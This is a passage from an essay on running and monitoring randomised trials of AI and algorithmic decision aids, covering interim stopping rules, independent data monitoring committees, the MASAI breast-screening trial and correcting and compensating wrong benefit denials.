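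Researchers in Colorado randomised households so that siblings were in the same group and a family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. In a similar trial elsewhere, researchers had randomised by day and team, so families could move between groups. However, about 170 social workers in Colorado handled households both with and without a score. If the score taught them what to look for, they may have made better decisions about families without one, and the trial would have underestimated the score's benefit.

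The tool had an AUROC of 0.76, the same as the New Zealand model whose shadow trial the minister stopped. Both tools made many mistakes, but the social workers in Colorado could combine the score with the current allegation, which the model did not use. They could also act if a child seemed to be in danger. Asking for consent would have been difficult because families often never learn that somebody has reported them, and a letter about the trial would have told them.

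In the Wisconsin trial, which Imai and colleagues published in 2023, a judge received a risk assessment in a random selection of nearly 1,900 cases before deciding whether to release someone awaiting trial. Overall, the assessment made little difference to the judge's decisions. Imai and colleagues found no sign that seeing it in one case affected later cases, but Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues thought their test might have been too weak. Because the trial involved only one judge, adding more cases could not have shown how a different judge would respond.

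In the much larger hiring experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice system, or a choice between the two. Recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 18% more likely to start a job. Among those who had a choice, 78% chose the AI. Offering only some applicants a choice showed what they preferred while preserving the comparison between the other two groups. But the experiment measured the success of an interviewer, so its results don't show whether a checker would prevent wrongful rejections.

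The Georgia State trial shows the risk of relying on one successful site. The university randomly assigned 520 students to an intensive advising programme that included computer-generated warnings and 517 to ordinary advising. After six years, the programme group's graduation rate was 7% higher. Eleven institutions took part in the wider experiment, and only Georgia State had significant gains. If the programme had no effect anywhere, at least one of the 11 would still show a significant gain on any one measure by chance about a quarter of the time.

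The gains at Georgia State may be real, since students there also earned more credits and better grades. But only five specially trained advisers worked with the programme's students during the trial, usually three at a time, so the trial can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of having one of those advisers. Schechtman and colleagues examined the advisers' records and estimated that about two-thirds of their actions plausibly drew on information the algorithm couldn't have included, such as a student's money troubles. A college that bought only the software might therefore see smaller gains.

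Penda Health increased exposure more gradually in Kenya. Korom and colleagues report that in February 2024 it introduced a version of AI Consult that gave feedback only when a clinician pressed a button. The later version read every consultation automatically, and Penda ran it in shadow mode for some officers before the randomised trial. In that trial, Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers rather than patients, so no officer worked with AI Consult for one patient and without it for the next.

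That choice made the trial less informative. Each officer saw about 94 of the 9,691 patients. If an officer's patients were as similar to one another as a caseworker's denials in the benefits-office example, the trial would have provided about as much information as 3,400 independent patients. Even so, its result was compatible with at most about one extra treatment failure per 1,000 patients, which is good evidence against a large increase in harm.

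But the officers seldom followed red alerts in full, so counting alerts would greatly overestimate patients' exposure to the checker's influence. If Penda persuades its officers to follow the advice more often, both the benefits of good alerts and the harm from bad ones may increase, and the clinics will need to measure treatment failures again.

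## Monitoring, stopping and putting errors right

The benefits office can stop a harmful trial in time only if it notices the harm. The easiest way to look for wrong denials is to count successful appeals, but many people with a good case never appeal. Some don't realise that the office made a mistake. Others are ill, can't read the letter or have given up.

Appeals can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose that one wrongly refused household in five usually appeals, so the control group's 50 wrong denials lead to 10 appeals. If caseworkers relax, the checked group has 20 errors that the checker missed and 35 new ones. The new errors may fall mostly on people who struggle with paperwork, and perhaps only one in ten of them appeals. On average, the number of appeals from the checked group would be

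20 × 0.2 + 35 × 0.1 = 7.5.

Appeals would be a quarter lower than in the control group, although there were five more wrong denials.

Somebody has to reread a random sample of denials, whether or not the applicants complained. The assessor should come from outside the office and shouldn't know which trial group a file belongs to. States already have people with the right skills, because federal quality-control rules require states to re-examine random samples of SNAP denials as well as payments. A file may lack the document that would prove the claim, so the assessor should also telephone some of the households.

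The office should count wrong denials both before and after the second reviewer's corrections, since the count before corrections shows much sooner whether caseworkers have become less careful. It should also record how long each household waited for its money. It should count wrong approvals too, because caseworkers could otherwise make the trial look successful by approving every doubtful claim. If a family loses its home after a refusal, someone should investigate immediately, without waiting for a pattern.

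### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An office that checks its results every month and stops at the first striking difference will often be misled by chance. A single look at the data has the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, and every further look adds to it. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that five equally spaced looks raise the risk to 14%, and ten raise it to 19%. The increase is smaller than for five unrelated tests, which would raise the risk to 23%, because each look includes the data from earlier ones and so the results tend to agree.

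Researchers have often ignored this problem. Pocock described a survey of 40 cancer trials in which researchers had looked at interim results in 33. Of the 38 trials whose researchers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Companies that compare versions of a website face the same problem. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, checking the results four times without correcting for it raised the false-alarm rate above 11%.

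The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. With five looks, Pocock's rule stops a trial only if chance would produce the difference less than 1.58% of the time, which brings the overall risk back to 5%. Other rules are much stricter at the start, when results fluctuate most. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives these thresholds:

| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
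|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0005% | 0.13% | 0.85% | 2.28% | 4.17% |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach a conclusion at the end. In his example, a lymphoma trial, tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. Chance would produce a gap that wide about 4% of the time, which would count as significant if the data were analysed only once. It didn't after five analyses, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

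A trial that stops early for benefit also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because trials are more likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look good. In the chapter's simulation of a treatment with a true effect of 0.35, the average estimated effect among trials that reached significance was 0.53.

### A first look at the benefits-office trial

Suppose the office's trial lasts five months, with the results reviewed at the end of each month. Ten of the 20 caseworkers use the checker. Each of the 20 issues 50 denials a month, and an assessor rereads all 1,000.

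If the caseworkers with the checker have become less careful, the assessor finds that they made 85 wrong denials in the first month, before the second reviewer's corrections, compared with 50 in the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 2% of the time, after allowing for the similarity between denials by the same caseworker. That isn't enough to stop the trial under any of the rules in the table.

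A reviewer could reasonably ask for a looser rule for harm. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guide for organisations that run medical trials, says it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If the office pauses whenever a harmful difference passes the ordinary 5% test, it will pause after the first month. Over five looks, the risk of a false alarm about harm would be about 7%, half of Pocock's 14%, because chance differences are as likely to favour the checker as to count against it. Under Pocock's stricter threshold, the risk would be 2.5%.

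The extra false alarms are worth accepting because, if caseworkers really have become less alert, another four months would cause 140 more households to lose their benefit, and none of them volunteered. But a false alarm that ends the trial also does harm, because a working checker with alert caseworkers prevents 30 households a month in a group of this size from losing their benefit. The office can keep most of that protection by pausing the trial instead. While the assessor investigates, the second reviewer would read each denial before the letter goes out if the caseworker had been using the checker.

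The reviewer should be much more cautious about stopping for benefit. If caseworkers were still alert after a month, the checked group would have 20 wrong denials after correction and the control group 50. Chance would produce that gap less than 1% of the time, so Pocock's rule would allow the office to end the trial and adopt the checker. But the caseworkers might then relax in the second month. The office should not stop for benefit until caseworkers have had time to get used to the checker.

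Rereading only 20 denials from each caseworker would cut the assessor's work by 60%. But at the same error rates, the evidence would probably not be strong enough to trigger a pause until the second look, by which time another 35 households would have lost their benefit.

### Data monitoring committees

The people running a trial shouldn't also monitor its results. They usually hope it will succeed, and knowing which group is doing better can influence how they run it. Many medical trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, made up of outsiders who examine the results while the trial is running.

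The FDA recommends that the committee include a statistician and clinicians who know the field. A trial with unusually high risks may also need an ethicist. The organisation responsible for the trial, known as the sponsor, usually appoints and pays the members. They should have no other financial connection with a commercial sponsor or its direct competitors, and people with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. Before the committee first looks at the trial's data, the members and the sponsor should agree on a charter that sets out when the committee will meet, what it will see and what it may recommend.

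Usually only the committee and the statistician who prepares its figures see the results for each group, while ethics boards generally see combined figures. In the benefits office, an ethics board would learn that the assessor had found 135 wrong denials before correction, more than the usual 100, but couldn't tell whether the checker was responsible.

The committee can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, and most often recommends continuing, but the sponsor makes the final decision. The committee isn't bound by the statistical thresholds, which *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) advises committees to treat as one piece of evidence among several. This advice suits the benefits office, where 85 wrong denials before correction would show that caseworkers had become less careful but wouldn't prove that applicants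 were worse off overall.

American regulations require an independent monitoring committee for only one kind of trial, emergency research in which some patients can't give consent. The same reasoning applies to a benefits trial in which applicants can't refuse to take part. Somebody independent should at least monitor what happens to them.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

Organisers can plan a safety check before anyone takes part, as they did in Sweden's MASAI trial. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish screening programme, and the trial tested whether AI could reduce that work without missing cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported the planned safety analysis in 2023 in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

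Women learned about the trial from their screening invitation and could opt out, which 127 of 80,160 did. A computer then randomly assigned each examination to a group. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and decided which women to call back for more tests.

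The main danger was that a single radiologist would miss cancers a second would have caught. Screening normally found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers planned to consider halting the trial if the rate in the AI group fell to 3. They scheduled the analysis for when 80,000 women had enrolled. In the meantime, they checked that the overall share of women called back didn't drop below its usual 2.1%, because a drop might mean radiologists were missing cancers.

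The rate stayed well above the limit, so the trial continued. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The first three rows of the table come from the safety analysis and the last two from the final results.

| | With AI | Without AI |
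|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The safety check was good but came late, after about 40,000 women had been screened with AI. If the detection rate had really fallen from 5 to 3 per 1,000, radiologists would have missed about 80 cancers by then. Lång and colleagues calculated that they needed 80,000 women to rule out that worst case with more than 80% power. By the usual formula, however, about 16,000 women in each group would have given an 80% chance of detecting such a fall. An extra check at that point could have limited missed cancers to about 32.

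Lång and colleagues also say that a result was "internally reported" to inform the decision to continue, and they don't mention an independent committee. An outside committee would almost certainly have let the trial go on with such reassuring figures, but having one would have mattered more if the rate had been 3.5.

A minimum detection rate also can't protect women from overdiagnosis. Radiologists in the AI group found 60 cancers at the earliest stage, before they had spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the control group. Some of these early cancers would never have caused illness, so finding more of them may lead to unnecessary treatment.

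The trial mainly measured how many cancers appeared between screenings, which required at least two years of follow-up. The registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defined success as at most 20% more of these cancers in the AI group. The final estimate was 12% fewer, and the results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI procedure narrowly met the target. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* correctly reported fewer cancers between screenings, but chance would produce a difference that large about 41% of the time if the AI made no difference. The higher share of cancers that screening caught is better evidence in the AI's favour.

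### Who could watch a trial in a benefits office or a firm?

MASAI's researchers could use a cancer registry to find cases that screening had missed. No registry lists people who were wrongly refused food assistance, so a committee for the benefits office would depend on the assessor to find them. The committee could be small, since a university statistician, a benefits lawyer and a former applicant would cover most of the necessary knowledge. A state auditor could appoint them so that the office didn't choose who monitored it. For short trials, the FDA suggests that an independent monitor might be enough instead of a committee.

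The ethics board that approved the trial is poorly placed to monitor it. IPA, a non-profit that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, explains that ethics boards "are not investigative bodies" and can't be responsible for what researchers don't tell them. IPA has its own procedure for assessing risky projects and adding extra monitoring where necessary.

An organisation can also set up monitoring for trials that don't count as research. IDinsight's *Research Ethics Policy* covers all of the consultancy's work for clients, including evaluations for their private use. Staff must report any harm caused by a study or the programme under study, and an ethics committee can recommend suspending the project. Staff who don't trust the committee can go to an ombudsman. The committee has one outside member, but most of its members work for IDinsight, so it is less independent than the FDA would want.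 It does at least give staff a clear place to report harm.

A benefits office would also have to decide what happens when its managers disagree with the committee. The Robodebt pilot's managers never sent its worst result to the head of the department, so a committee that can only make recommendations may achieve little. The trial's charter could state that a recommendation to pause takes effect immediately, and that only the head of the agency can reverse it, in writing and with reasons sent to the ethics board. The elected government would still make the final decision, but nobody could overrule the committee by ignoring its report.

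Private firms don't have to appoint a committee, and a vendor that appoints one can usually dismiss it. The vendor's customers have more power. An employer testing a checker on job applications could require in the contract that an outside committee see the results and be able to pause the trial. The committee would need experienced recruiters to reread a random sample of rejected applications. Two recruiters should read each one separately, because no rule settles who deserves an interview and they would often disagree.

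### Reopening decisions and paying people back

Once the assessor finds a wrong denial, the office should correct it without waiting for the household to ask. Federal SNAP rules already require this when a state discovers that its own mistake cost a household benefits, though they generally limit repayment to twelve months' worth. Relying on appeals would fail because a SNAP household normally has 90 days to request a hearing, so people refused in the first month of a five-month trial would lose that right before the final results came out.

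The office could go further and guarantee that nobody will end up worse off because of the trial. Nothing in the files distinguishes the checked group's 35 new wrong denials from the other 20, so the office would have to compensate all 55 households to keep that promise. It would be fair to compensate the 50 wrongly denied households in the control group too, since the office knowingly left them without the checker.

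Suppose the benefit is worth $300 a month, and the assessor finds all 105 errors a month later. The back payments would come to $31,500, but the office owed that money anyway. Paying each household a further $150 for late fees and the trouble of going without the money would add $15,750.

Households shouldn't have to prove that somebody was at fault to be compensated. A caseworker who reads a file slightly less carefully has made an ordinary mistake, and a family without money for food is in no position to argue about it. German law already requires organisers of drug trials to carry insurance that pays injured participants even if nobody is liable, and the second Robodebt settlement includes fixed payments without proof of loss. In the US, if a study involves more than minimal risk, the Common Rule requires researchers to explain whether any compensation is available for injuries, but it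 doesn't require them to provide any. IDinsight's policy lists referral to support services as a possible response to harm, but doesn't mention compensation.

### Cost and distorted behaviour

Rereading 1,000 files a month is expensive, and a small county may not be able to afford it. The county could share an assessor with other counties or reread only a sample, but with a sample it would detect harm later and leave some errors uncorrected. The cost of back pay is a weak reason to object, because the office owes applicants that money whether or not it finds its mistakes.

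Compensation may also change how people behave. Managers might press the assessor to find fewer errors, which is another reason for the assessor to work elsewhere. Caseworkers might approve doubtful claims to avoid payouts, and the office would discover this only if it had counted wrong approvals from the start. Most seriously, the office might skip the trial. If it owes compensation for mistakes in a trial but not for the same mistakes after a full launch, launching the checker untested becomes cheaper. Promising the same compensation during the first six months of ordinary use would remove most of that incentive.

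An office may also keep quiet about a trial that went badly, because its managers fear the headlines or its contract with the vendor forbids publication. If 40 offices tested a useless checker, about one would find a significant benefit by chance, and if only that office published, readers would not see the results that could correct it. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known international code for medical research, requires researchers to make negative results public. The office could register its trial in advance, as MASAI's researchers did, and refuse any contract that restricts publication. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, also recommends that researchers explain any early looks at the data and any stopping rules. Readers can then tell whether a trial ended as planned or was stopped when the figures happened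 to look best.

### Harm that money can't undo

Back pay does little for a family that spent its rent money on food and was evicted before the office found the mistake. Compensation can't undo the spread of a cancer that was missed for a year. The organisers have to prevent errors that cause this kind of harm, or correct them while they are still small, and a promise to pay afterwards doesn't justify taking a bigger risk.

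The benefits office could ask every applicant about eviction notices, empty cupboards and medical diets, and have a second reviewer read those files before any refusal goes out. It could also pay first and check afterwards. Suppose that 50 of the 500 applicants in the checked group are in such an emergency and 17% of their denials are wrong. Giving each of the 50 a provisional payment of $300 would protect eight or nine eligible households. About 41 others would receive money they weren't entitled to, at a cost of roughly $12,500, or nearly $1,500 for each household protected. The office would need separate funds for this, because it can't spend SNAP money on people it has found ineligible. If it can't find the funds or the reviewers, it should leave those households out of the trial and have caseworkers handle their files without the checker.

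Medicine has fewer options of this kind, because treating everyone provisionally for cancer would be far worse than missing a few cases. MASAI's organisers instead kept a radiologist on every mammogram and watched the call-back rate from the start. Those precautions could reduce missed cancers but not eliminate them, and ordinary screening misses some too. A reviewer can accept that risk if the trial adds little to it and the knowledge is important. The organisers should then tell the women plainly that some mistakes can't be put right.
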